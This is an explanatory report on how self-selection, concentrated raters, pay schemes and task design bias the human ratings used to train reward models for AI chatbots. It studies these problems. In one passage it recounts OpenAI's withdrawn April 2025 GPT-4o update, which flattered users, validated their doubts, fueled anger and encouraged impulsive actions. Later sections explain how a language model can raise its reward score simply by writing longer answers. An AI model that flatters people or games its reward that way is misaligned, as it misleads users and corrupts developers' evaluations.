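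Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that by the end of May, the Delphi-Facebook estimate of adults with a first vaccine dose was 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53%. The Household Pulse estimate was 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues found that a much smaller survey by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per round, was only 4.2 points off. They calculated that the effective sample size of the Delphi-Facebook survey fell below 10.

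The Delphi-Facebook survey invited a random sample of Facebook's active users every day, so it was not an opt-in panel. But people who don't use Facebook had no chance of being invited, and most of those invited didn't reply. A vendor that draws raters at random from its own list of workers has the same problem, because the random draw provides no information about people who aren't on the list.

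In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), the survey's designers replied to an early draft of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that they built it to detect changes from day to day and differences between places, not to produce a single national figure. If the bias stays roughly constant, it cancels out when researchers compare one week or one state with another.

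Reinhart and Tibshirani compared the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate with the CDC's. The match was poor at the end of March but close by early May, after every adult had become eligible, with a rank correlation of 0.8. They estimate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people on March 27, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states as well as the survey did. The draft had put the survey's effective sample size for the national figure at only 20. They add that Meng's ρ reflects every kind of error, including people misreporting whether they have had the vaccine, so a large ρ doesn't prove that the respondents were unrepresentative.

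The argument about comparisons also applies to RLHF, because reward models learn from comparisons. If some raters are harsh about everything, their harshness affects both answers and cancels out. But if the people who join are unusually fond of long or flattering answers, the bias favors one answer and doesn't cancel out. Selection does the most harm when it is related to the difference the raters are judging.

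Surveys in other countries had similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India with the official vaccination register. The Facebook-based survey had a median sample of 25,000 and overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. The other had a median sample of 2,700 and was off by 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points among adults under 60. Seven of the eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 underestimated vaccination, but most of the 34 overestimated it, so a correction based on the first few months would have been wrong later in the year.

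### Why a low response rate doesn't prove a large bias

A survey's response rate is the share of eligible people invited who answer. *Standard Definitions*, the manual on response rates from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), warns against judging a survey by this rate, because the rate alone can't show whether nonresponse has caused error, or how much.

As in the example with two halves, the bias depends on how the groups' rates compare, not on how low both are.

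A high response rate does limit how wrong the result could be. In the *Digest* poll, 23.8% of people replied, and 42.9% of them favored Roosevelt. His support across the whole list could have been anything from 10%, if no nonrespondent favored him, to 86%, if all of them did. With a response rate of 90% and the same split, the range would have been 39% to 49%, and the editors would at least have known roughly how much support he had among the people on their list.

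People can also calculate response rates misleadingly. Answering a probability-based panel's survey takes several stages, and the response rate has to combine the rates at every stage. NORC's *Response rate transparency in panels* explains that the most common misuse is to report one stage's rate as if it were the overall rate. Suppose 10% of the people invited join a panel, 80% of those are still members when a survey begins, and 60% of those members complete it. A company could advertise the 60% from the last stage, but the response rate is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 4.8%.

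### Rater pools and users' clicks

An opt-in rater pool has no response rate. When a vendor recruits raters by advertising online, nobody knows how many people saw the advertisement and decided not to sign up. The vendor can report what share of its raters finished a batch, but that share leaves out everyone who never joined. Filling quotas for age or sex doesn't solve the problem. OPRE's *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (2024), a US government research brief, notes that quotas can't eliminate selection bias in the pool that participants come from.

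Direct evidence on who turns down rating work is scarce. To measure how much their absence biases the results of a particular task, researchers would need ratings from people who normally decline such work.

Feedback from a model's own users involves another kind of self-selection. Chatbots often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside an answer, and most users can ignore them. People may click only when an answer delights or annoys them, so the chance of taking part can depend on the answer as well as the person. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, also choose whether to vote.

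Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 users and 8,000 of them are satisfied. If 0.5% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 3% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer receives 40 positive clicks and 60 negative ones. Only 40% of the clicks are positive, although 80% of the users are satisfied. Now suppose the developer makes the chatbot more complimentary. The same number of users are satisfied, but 1.5% of them now click thumbs-up, which makes 120 positive clicks out of 180. The positive share rises from 40% to 67%, and the developer may conclude that the answers have improved.

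### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-4o model partly on users' clicks, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

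OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the sycophancy because user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

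OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

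The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case shows that user approval can mislead a developer, but it isn't clear that self-selection was the reason. People who click may like flattery more than people who don't, which would be a selection bias. But most users might have approved of a flattering answer if asked on the spot and regretted it later, in which case ratings from even a perfect random sample of users would have misled OpenAI. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, leans toward the second explanation. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises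 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The trial before the launch is weak evidence for the same conclusion. How people use a product gives some information about those who never click, and OpenAI describes the trial's signals as positive overall. But it doesn't report the results for each measure, how many users clicked, or how they differed from the rest, so nobody can calculate the selection bias. OpenAI also made several changes at once, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the clicks.

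A developer could separate the two explanations with an experiment. It would ask users in randomly chosen conversations for a rating and work hard to get replies, perhaps by paying for them. If these users liked flattery less than those who rate unprompted, self-selection would be at least part of the cause. Asking the same people again a week later would show whether their opinions had changed. As one of its planned remedies, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in test phase for users who are interested in giving feedback. That may help find faults, but it won't answer this question because those users would be self-selected as well.

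### Records a developer can keep

Survey organizations account for everyone they try to reach. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions Webinar Final Slides Handout* (2024) lists four main outcomes, and a developer or vendor could adapt them for each rating task:

| Outcome in a survey | Equivalent in a rating task |
|---|---|
| Completed interview | The rater finished the task |
| Eligible, but no interview | The rater qualified but ignored the offer, refused it or quit partway |
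| Unknown eligibility | Nobody knows whether the person qualified, for example because they never replied |
| Not eligible | The person fell outside the target population |

Raters who fail a screening test need their own category. If the target population is a country's adults, an adult who disagreed with the researchers on the test is still part of that population. Recording that person as ineligible would hide the developer's choice to exclude them.

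These records are easiest to keep when a vendor offers work to named people, because it knows who received each offer. On an open crowdwork site, the operator may be able to count how many workers viewed a task, though some will only have glanced at it. For users' clicks, the developer can record how many answers it displayed with buttons and how many received a click, separately for each version of the model. In the thumbs-up example, the number of clicks rose from 100 to 180 per 10,000 users. A developer who tracked this would have seen that more people were clicking, and that the two percentages might therefore not be comparable.

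Recording refusals and dropouts separately for each task is important because the same pool can be biased on one subject and accurate on another. Eckman and colleagues point out that if people who do rating work are less likely than others to judge a text toxic, a model trained on their ratings will learn to label fewer texts as toxic. The same could happen within a pool if the most sensitive raters avoid violent or sexual material.

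Developers have one advantage over pollsters because a rater who refuses a task has often completed others. Suppose a vendor offers 400 raters a batch of violent stories, and 150 decline or quit. If all 400 had already judged the same set of milder stories, the vendor could compare the two groups' earlier ratings. If the 150 had flagged 50% of the milder stories as harmful and the other 250 had flagged 35%, the ratings of the violent stories would probably understate how harmful the full pool would find those stories.

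## Limiting reliance on a few frequent raters

A rater's influence also depends on how much work they do, which can vary widely. Someone who judges 2,000 pairs of answers has 100 times the influence of someone who judges 20.

Frequent participation can affect ratings in three ways. First, when a few people supply most of the data, their tastes and mistakes count for more than anyone intended. Second, people who repeat a task learn what it rewards. Third, people who do a lot of paid work may be there mainly for the money, and payment per task rewards speed. A developer has to tell these effects apart because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, hourly pay removes a reason to rush, but it doesn't stop one person from working ten times as many hours as everyone else.

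### How few people fill online panels

*Professional respondents in non-probability online panels* (Hillygus, Jackson and Young, 2014) cites a 2006 estimate that fewer than 1% of members of the ten largest US market research panels had completed 34% of the questionnaires. It also cites an analysis of 16 American and British panels in which the average member belonged to four panels, so buying answers from several companies doesn't guarantee that they come from different people.

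The same is true of Amazon's MTurk site. The company reported 500,000 registered workers, but Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimated how many a researcher could actually reach. They used a method from ecology. To count fish, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

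In one example, two large surveys ran on MTurk at the same time in 2015. The first had 9,950 participants and the second had 3,014, of whom 1,839 (61%) also took the first. If the first survey reached the same share of all available workers, there were about 16,300 of them (9,950 / 0.61). The true number was probably somewhat higher, because very active workers are likely to take both surveys, which inflates the overlap.

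For their main estimate, Stewart and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the method to 114,460 sessions that 33,408 workers completed for seven laboratories between 2012 and 2015. They estimated that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months and that half of them would leave within about seven months. More than a third of the workers had taken part in studies for more than one laboratory. Earlier research that Stewart and colleagues cite pooled 132 batches of academic studies on MTurk and found that the busiest 10% of workers had completed 41% of the sessions.

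Better-paid tasks didn't reach more workers. The best-paid quarter of tasks drew on an estimated 6,200 workers, compared with 8,400 for the worst-paid quarter. Larger batches did reach more, with the largest drawing on 11,400 workers and the smallest on 3,400. Stewart and colleagues think active workers find new tasks quickly and crowd out the others. They didn't vary pay or batch size in an experiment, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern. But a developer who releases rating work in small, well-paid batches should at least check whether the same people are taking all of it.

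### WebGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references. To train it, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through the vendor Surge AI. They wrote about 6,200 example answers and made about 21,500 comparisons, but the five busiest contractors supplied around half of the data. An example took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so each of the five would have worked roughly 500 hours, or three months full time.

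A simple measure of concentration is the effective number of raters:

K = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one rater's share of the data. If 56 people contribute equally, K is 56, and if one person supplies all the data, K is 1. In WebGPT's case, suppose the top five raters supplied 10% each and the other 51 split the remaining half equally. The top five squared shares add up to 0.05 and the other 51 add up to about 0.005, so K is 1 / 0.055, or about 18.

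The shares within each group were almost certainly unequal, which would make the real figure lower. If the busiest person had supplied 25% of the data, the next busiest 10%, and the other three 5% each, K would have been no more than about 12.

Anthropic's early feedback data also came mostly from a few raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited US workers with MTurk's "Master" qualification to talk to a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so K could not have been above about 31, however many others took part.

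Bai and colleagues then reviewed the conversations of only these prolific workers and kept the workers whose writing was varied and sophisticated. The selected group, which regularly received the priority tasks, had about 30 members, half from MTurk and half from Upwork. The MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers tended to take on more work and that payment per task encouraged quicker conversations. The average MTurk worker in the group produced four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker, and K for the group was at most about 22.

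Developers rarely publish figures like these, and the WebGPT and Anthropic pools are both several years old. Community Alignment, a more recent public dataset of preferences, also has a few very busy raters. For newer pools, the vendor Mercor's figure of about 30,000 professionals a week doesn't show how evenly people share the work on any one project.

### What repeated ratings from one person are worth

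A developer may want to know how often people choose the longer of two answers. Some raters like long answers more than others do, so two choices by the same person tend to be more alike than two choices by different people. Let r be the correlation between two choices by the same rater, and let σ² be the variance of a single choice. The variance of the average of m choices by that rater is:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

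Without the correlation, the variance of the average would be σ² / m. The extra term appears because the m choices form m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds a covariance of rσ² to the variance of the total. Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose 100 raters make 100 comparisons each and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 comparisons are worth about 1,700 independent ones. If 1,000 raters made 10 comparisons each, the design effect would be 1.45, and the 10,000 comparisons would be worth about 6,900 independent ones.

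Even a correlation of 0.05 matters. If people choose the longer answer half the time on average, this correlation means that individual raters' rates typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points. Collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't average out these differences. With 100 raters, even a million comparisons would give less precision than 2,000 independent ones.

When some raters do more than others, m becomes the total number of ratings divided by K. If the shares in the WebGPT example also held for its 21,500 comparisons, each effective rater made about 1,180 of them. With an r of 0.05, the 21,500 comparisons would be worth about 360 independent ones as evidence of a general taste for long answers.

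The rest of OpenAI's comparisons were still useful, because they covered many different questions and a reward model can learn from each of them which references or explanations were better. The loss applies to habits that differ between raters, such as a liking for length, caution or a formal tone. The value of r should be close to zero for tasks on which careful people nearly always agree, and higher for matters of taste. A large K does not correct for self-selection.

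### Whether frequent respondents answer badly

Survey researchers have long suspected that professional respondents are careless, but the evidence is mixed. Hillygus and colleagues examined this suspicion in a survey of 1,000 US adults from YouGov's opt-in panel, run before and after the 2010 congressional election. On average, participants reported taking 4.5 surveys in the previous four weeks and belonging to 2.3 panels.

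The frequent respondents didn't rush, taking 44 minutes on average compared with 39 for the others, though the difference wasn't significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and similar characteristics. They were no more likely to give the same answer to a whole set of questions, and those who had taken more surveys were less likely to drop out before the second interview. But they skipped more questions, answered "don't know" more often and gave more junk answers to open questions. Most of these links disappeared when the researchers also controlled for political knowledge, so some of the "don't know" answers may have been truthful.

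The frequent respondents were also more like the general public. When asked which party controlled the House of Representatives, 91% of people who belonged to one panel answered correctly, compared with 74% of people in three or more. In a telephone survey of a probability sample a few months later, 38% did. Hillygus and colleagues suspect that the occasional respondents took part because they liked politics and the frequent ones because they wanted the payment. Excluding the frequent respondents would therefore have made the sample less representative. The result comes from one company's long political survey, so it may not hold for other subjects.

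People who rate AI answers only occasionally may be unusually interested in AI, while the busiest raters may treat rating as a job like any other. A developer could check for this by asking all its raters how often they use chatbots before deciding whether to drop the busiest.

More recently, *Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2024) used browsing records, rather than people's own reports, to study three groups of Americans who agreed to share their web history. By the most conservative measure, survey professionals made up about a third of the people from Lucid, a marketplace that pools many panels, about 8% of those from YouGov and under 2% of those recruited through Facebook advertisements. The professionals finished surveys faster, but there was only weak evidence that they answered sets of questions carelessly, and their opinions were no less stable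 over time. However, they were much more likely to try to take the same questionnaire twice.

One reason for the mixed results is that people who want the money may be willing to work for it, as *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels* points out. In the earlier MTurk research that Stewart and colleagues cite, the busiest workers were more often alone and less often watching television or chatting online while they worked. But Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study that found substantial inattention even among experienced MTurk workers with the "Master" qualification, which Anthropic had used for its invitations.

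Practice can distort results even when people are careful. The same MTurk research tested 100 workers on well-known trick puzzles and on new puzzles with the same structure. More experienced workers did better on the familiar puzzles but not on the new ones, so they had probably learned the answers rather than become better at reasoning. A developer who reuses the same screening questions may likewise end up measuring how often raters have seen them.

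Practice can both improve and harm a rater's work. Bai and colleagues expect that the quality of their workers probably improved during the project. But they also say that, because they discouraged workers from repeating themselves, people who had done the task many times may have drifted toward more esoteric conversations. They suggest that workers' expectations may also have changed as they got used to better models. If so, the same answer could receive a different rating later in the project.

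Payment per task gives raters another reason to stop paying attention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as either considering a comparison carefully or picking at random. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A hurried rater who considers only half of the comparisons would pick A 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of the time. Because the random picks pull the rate toward 50%, a reward model fitted to this rater's choices would score A only about 0.6 above B, instead of 1.4.

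### How audience panels limit length of service

Audience companies face a mild form of the practice problem, because members of a people-meter panel must identify themselves every time they watch. A 1989 report on the US service found that recorded viewing fell slightly the longer people had been on the panel. *Development of a rotation strategy for the New Zealand peoplemeter panel* (Danaher and Beed, 1992) reports that the effect was strongest among guests and among women aged 18 to 34. The drop among guests suggests that some households tired of registering their visitors, though the figures can't show whether people watched less or just recorded less.

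New Zealand's broadcasters responded to the American debate with a contract that required a completely new panel in May 1992, after two years. Danaher and Beed write that little thought had gone into whether this was practical or how it would affect the ratings. If a company replaces everyone at once and viewing appears to fall by 5%, nobody can tell whether viewers' habits have changed or only the panel has. Danaher and Beed simulated the panel's future membership to compare ways of rotating its members.

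US radio ratings show the opposite pressure, to keep panel members longer. Nielsen measures radio listening with portable meters that panel members carry, and it used to retire households after about two years. In August 2025 it extended the limit to about three years because recruiting new homes was taking longer and the panel's size had begun to fluctuate. About 36% of members reach the full term, according to Nielsen's memo, which Venta (2025) reproduces in *Nielsen To Extend PPM Panel Lengths*. Keeping people longer would also free staff to work on groups that leave more quickly.

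Nielsen had found that listening didn't vary significantly with length of service after adjusting for demographic and market differences. The audio committee of the Media Rating Council, the industry body that reviews US audience measurement, approved the change on condition that Nielsen monitor the results. Nielsen plans to repeat the analysis and continues to remove households that don't follow the rules for carrying the meter, however long they have served. Even if practice has no effect, an unusual household can now influence a station's ratings for an extra year.

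### Choosing between caps, rotation and other remedies

The most direct way to reduce concentration is to cap each person's contribution. Survey companies often limit how often members may take surveys, but they have no agreed threshold. Hillygus and colleagues report that some researchers consider four surveys a month excessive, while others set the threshold at 30. For a rating project, it makes more sense to limit each rater's share of the data, because the developer can work out that limit from the desired value of K.

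If OpenAI had capped each rater at 2% of WebGPT's original comparisons, it would have discarded 40% of the data, all from the five busiest raters. Yet with an r of 0.05, the remaining 12,900 comparisons would provide as much evidence of raters' general tastes as about 970 independent ones, compared with about 360 for the full set. Discarding data can therefore improve an average that a few people dominate. Keeping every comparison but giving less weight to those from the busiest raters would be better still, since those comparisons also contain information about particular answers.

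The drawback of a cap is the loss of trained people. Nakano and colleagues gave contractors a video, detailed instructions and a paid trial lasting a few hours, and checked their work by hand. In the end, raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time. Bai and colleagues didn't select workers for agreement with researchers and found a rate of about 63%. The comparison gives some reason to keep people who have learned complicated rules, though it isn't a clean test of training because the two projects used different tasks and counted ties differently.

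Even so, training more people may cost less than developers fear. The five busiest WebGPT contractors did about 2,570 hours of work between them. Giving that work to 50 new people, each with a four-hour trial, would have added 200 hours, or 8%, and could have raised K from about 18 to about 100. The researchers would also have had more trial work to check, and some candidates would have failed. The extra expense is easiest to justify for questions of taste. When raters only apply a developer's written rules, a small experienced team may be the better choice.

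Caps on how much each rater contributes also require a reliable way to identify people. A vendor can count the work done from one account, but not the same person's work under another name or for another vendor. Two vendors that recruit from the same crowdwork site may be supplying the same raters. They could check for overlap before a project starts by comparing encrypted lists of worker IDs, without revealing who the workers are.

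Rotating raters limits the effects of practice, and developers can avoid New Zealand's problem by rotating them gradually. A developer with 60 raters on one-year terms would replace five a month. New and experienced raters could judge some of the same pairs, which would show whether their ratings differ. To find out whether experience caused a difference, the developer would also need to give each rater similar pairs at the start and end of their term, because people who stay for a year may have been different from the beginning.

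Hourly pay makes it easier to ask for careful work, as Bai and colleagues found with their Upwork contractors, but it is slower and doesn't prevent a few raters from doing much of the work. Nakano and colleagues paid their WebGPT contractors by the hour, and five people still did half the work. Hourly pay also doesn't remove every shortcut. WebGPT raters could flag a question as nonsensical and skip the rest of the comparison, and the researchers eventually removed the flag because they felt raters were overusing it. They also asked contractors which shortcuts they had found, an inexpensive check that other developers could copy.

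Developers could also pay raters a bonus for quality. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with one that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, as the number of checks grows, both approach the result a developer could achieve by observing effort perfectly, but the rising bonus does so faster. With four times as many checks, the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its original size under the rising bonus and a little under half under the fixed one. Either bonus can still reward conformity rather than care if that is what the checks measure.

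To measure how much a reward model has learned about particular raters, a developer has to split the data so that no rater appears in both the training and test sets. If the developer sets aside comparisons at random, the same busy raters will appear in both, and the model can score well by predicting their personal tastes. The InstructGPT team tested its reward models on raters whose choices it hadn't used for training.

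When a few raters supply most of the ratings, the developer can also retrain the reward model without each of the busiest raters in turn and count how many answers change rank. If removing one person reverses many rankings, the project needs to recruit more raters before collecting more ratings. New raters are also useful for the final evaluation. For one test, the WebGPT team (Nakano and colleagues) hired contractors who had never seen its detailed instructions, because it was concerned that its own criteria might not match those of real users. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The team still put more trust in its evaluation with the detailed instructions, partly because it was clearer what those raters were judging.

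## Designing rating tasks that discourage shortcuts

Recruiting more raters, or paying them by the hour, does little good if the task encourages people to skim. A developer controls much of what makes rating tiring or confusing, including the wording, the layout, the order of the items and the answer options. Some survey researchers have recently taken experiments they first ran on questionnaires and repeated them on rating tasks.

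### How people answer a question, and how they save effort

Eckman and colleagues explain that a person answering a survey question has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgment and match that judgment to one of the options. Suppose a rater has to say which of two answers about a headache medicine is more helpful. The rater reads both and decides what "helpful" means, recalls what they know about the medicine, weighs one answer against the other and picks a point on the scale.

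Each step can go wrong. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater may know nothing about the medicine, or may judge only the opening sentences. A rater who thinks both answers are bad may have no way to say so.

The task can also influence what raters recall. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports an experiment on eliciting raters' lived experience. The 60 people in the elicitation group gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the 44 in the control group, and spent no longer on each item. The developer's procedure changed the ratings, though neither average is the correct one.

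Going through all four steps carefully is hard work. The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the theory of satisficing in 1991 to explain how people avoid it. Some search their memory less thoroughly or weigh only part of what they find. Others skip recall and judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable. The theory predicts more satisficing when a question is difficult, and less when people have the ability and motivation to think it through.

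Survey researchers look for several signs of it:

- choosing the first acceptable option without considering the rest
- giving the same answer to a whole series of questions, known as straightlining
- agreeing with any statement, whatever it says
- answering "don't know" to avoid forming an opinion
- picking at random

None of these is proof, since a person may sincerely agree with every statement. But Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies showing that people don't read all the options in long lists, and other research that finds more shortcuts in longer surveys. *Satisficing*, an early paper on the theory, warns that these shortcuts can badly distort correlations. For example, if one rater gives every answer 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and tone, and another gives every answer 2 for both, the two qualities will seem correlated even if they are unrelated.

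Speeding and straightlining are well known in surveys but little studied in rating work, according to *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's (2025) doctoral thesis on labeling data. Beck's own experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that raters avoid effort. He showed people labels that he said an AI had produced and asked them to find the errors. They found fewer errors when they also had to correct them.

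Survey respondents learn to say "no" when a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. A rating form can create the same incentive if raters have to write an explanation only when they mark an answer as unsafe, because marking it as safe saves them time.

A developer can change difficulty more directly than the other two influences in Krosnick's theory. Motivation is harder to change. Beck cites an analysis of a forum for MTurk workers in which money was by far the most important reason for working. Beck also cites an experiment in which people did more labeling when they believed it would help medical research, but that doesn't show they labeled more carefully.

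### Experiments with screens, order and "don't know"

Small changes in a question can change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite a classic survey example in which people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more vulnerable to such effects than factual ones.

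Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of a rating task has similar effects. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific and asked them to judge whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person judged up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned designs. The same 3,000 tweets appeared in every design, with three people judging each one.

| Design | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
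|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People who saw both questions on one screen applied both labels least often. Satisficing would explain this, because someone who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other, while separate screens make people consider each label. But separate yes-or-no questions can encourage people to say "yes". The experiment had no correct labels for comparison, so the higher percentages from separate screens aren't necessarily more accurate.

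The differences carried over into models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each design and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%. The other four models scored between 79.2% and 80.2%, and their predictions agreed more closely with each other than with those of the one-screen model.

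The results for hate speech were mixed. The one-screen model scored 69.0%, in the middle of a range from 68.1% to 70.4%, and was slightly ahead on another measure. The test labels came from all five designs, four of which used separate screens, so a high score partly reflected agreement with those designs.

In an earlier experiment by Beck and others, which Kern and colleagues describe, separate screens reduced the share of tweets judged offensive from 40.0% to about 35%, whereas in the later study the share rose. A developer therefore can't assume that a split screen will produce more labels, and has to test it on the task in question.

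The order of the work also affects labels. In the last two designs in the table, people applied each label less often when it came in the second round of tweets, and Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. Beck and colleagues also found in 2024 that raters became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was small, and Eckman and colleagues note that the experiment couldn't show what caused it.

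One possible cause is a contrast effect, in which an extreme item makes the next one seem milder. A rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar pattern in their own scores. Texts that followed several highly subjective ones tended to get lower subjectivity scores than they might have after more objective ones. A run of terrible chatbot answers could likewise make a mediocre one look good. Giving each rater a different random order doesn't remove this effect, but it prevents the same items from always benefiting.

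Survey researchers have long disagreed about "don't know" options. Some think they let people avoid the effort of answering, while others think a forced opinion is worse than none. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, researchers offered the option to half the raters. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In another study, raters marked their labels as uncertain more often for some types of text, and the trained model performed poorly on the same types, so the marks were informative.

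The low figure may not hold for other tasks. WebGPT's raters overused a flag that let them skip the rest of a comparison, which suggests that an option is more tempting when it saves a lot of work. People may also choose a tie far more often than "don't know". In HUMAINE, a study in which people compared chatbots, participants chose a tie on trust and safety 65% of the time.

### Why the type of shortcut matters

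Two shortcuts that are equally common can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose that 70% of people who read carefully prefer answer A, but that in 20% of ratings the rater picks at random. The share of ratings for A will be:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

As with hurried raters paid per task, answer A's lead shrinks but A still wins, and a developer can recover the order of the answers by collecting more ratings.

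Now suppose that careful readers are evenly divided, but that in 20% of ratings the rater simply picks the longer answer. The share of ratings for the longer answer will be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%

A reward model fitted to these ratings would score the longer answer 0.41 higher, even though people who read both answers like them equally. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the mistake. A shorter answer would win only if more than 62.5% of careful readers preferred it, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. If this happens across many prompts, the reward model learns to reward length itself, and the language model can then raise its score by writing more.

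A habit of choosing the answer on the left could bias the results or only add noise, depending on how the answers are placed. If a developer always puts the new model's answer on the left and 20% of picks come from this habit, a true tie becomes a 60% win rate for the new model. If the program assigns the sides at random, the habit favors each model equally often and does no more harm than picking at random. A habit of choosing the longer answer has no such simple fix, because that answer is longer on either side.

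### Evidence that raters prefer long and confident answers

Raters who prefer longer answers aren't always taking a shortcut, since a longer answer may be more complete. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work. They had an AI model write versions of 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality, and recruited 51 experienced lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers compared two versions, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored versions separately against lists of criteria, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. A comparison also took a median of about two minutes, while scoring one version took nearly five.

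But the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues therefore created 300 further comparisons in which they rewrote the worse version to be longer than the better one. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the better versions' original advantage over chance. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it.

Suppose an answer originally wins 67% of the time, 17 points above chance. Length would account for about 11 of those points and everything else for about 6. With the lengths reversed, the answer would gain 6 points and lose 11 relative to chance, so it would win only about 45% of the time. Some of this preference for length may be good judgment, because covering exceptions and competing interpretations takes space, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But the lawyers may still be fast partly because they habitually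 pick the longer document.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians also tend to choose longer answers. The study covered 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians chose between medical answers and scored them for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. The clinicians marked accuracy failures in about half of the longer answers and a quarter of the shorter ones, though the longer answers may have dealt with harder cases or come from different models.

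In 39.0% of the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians preferred an answer they had not scored as more accurate than the other, and in 46.0% they preferred one they had not scored as less harmful. Most of these cases were ties. Clinicians preferred an answer they had rated as less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and one they had rated as more harmful only 4.0% of the time. When two answers seem equally accurate, clinicians can reasonably choose on other grounds.

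These figures therefore don't show that clinicians knowingly put length ahead of accuracy. But they may understate the problem. A clinician who misses an error in a long, well-organized answer will give it a good accuracy score, and a good overall impression can raise scores for particular qualities. Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, but clarity and completeness are not just superficial features.

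The preference for length varies in strength. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen answers in its data were only about three words longer on average than the rejected ones. AI judges also show this preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI models judging medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.3 places higher on one set of questions and up to 3 places higher in longer conversations.

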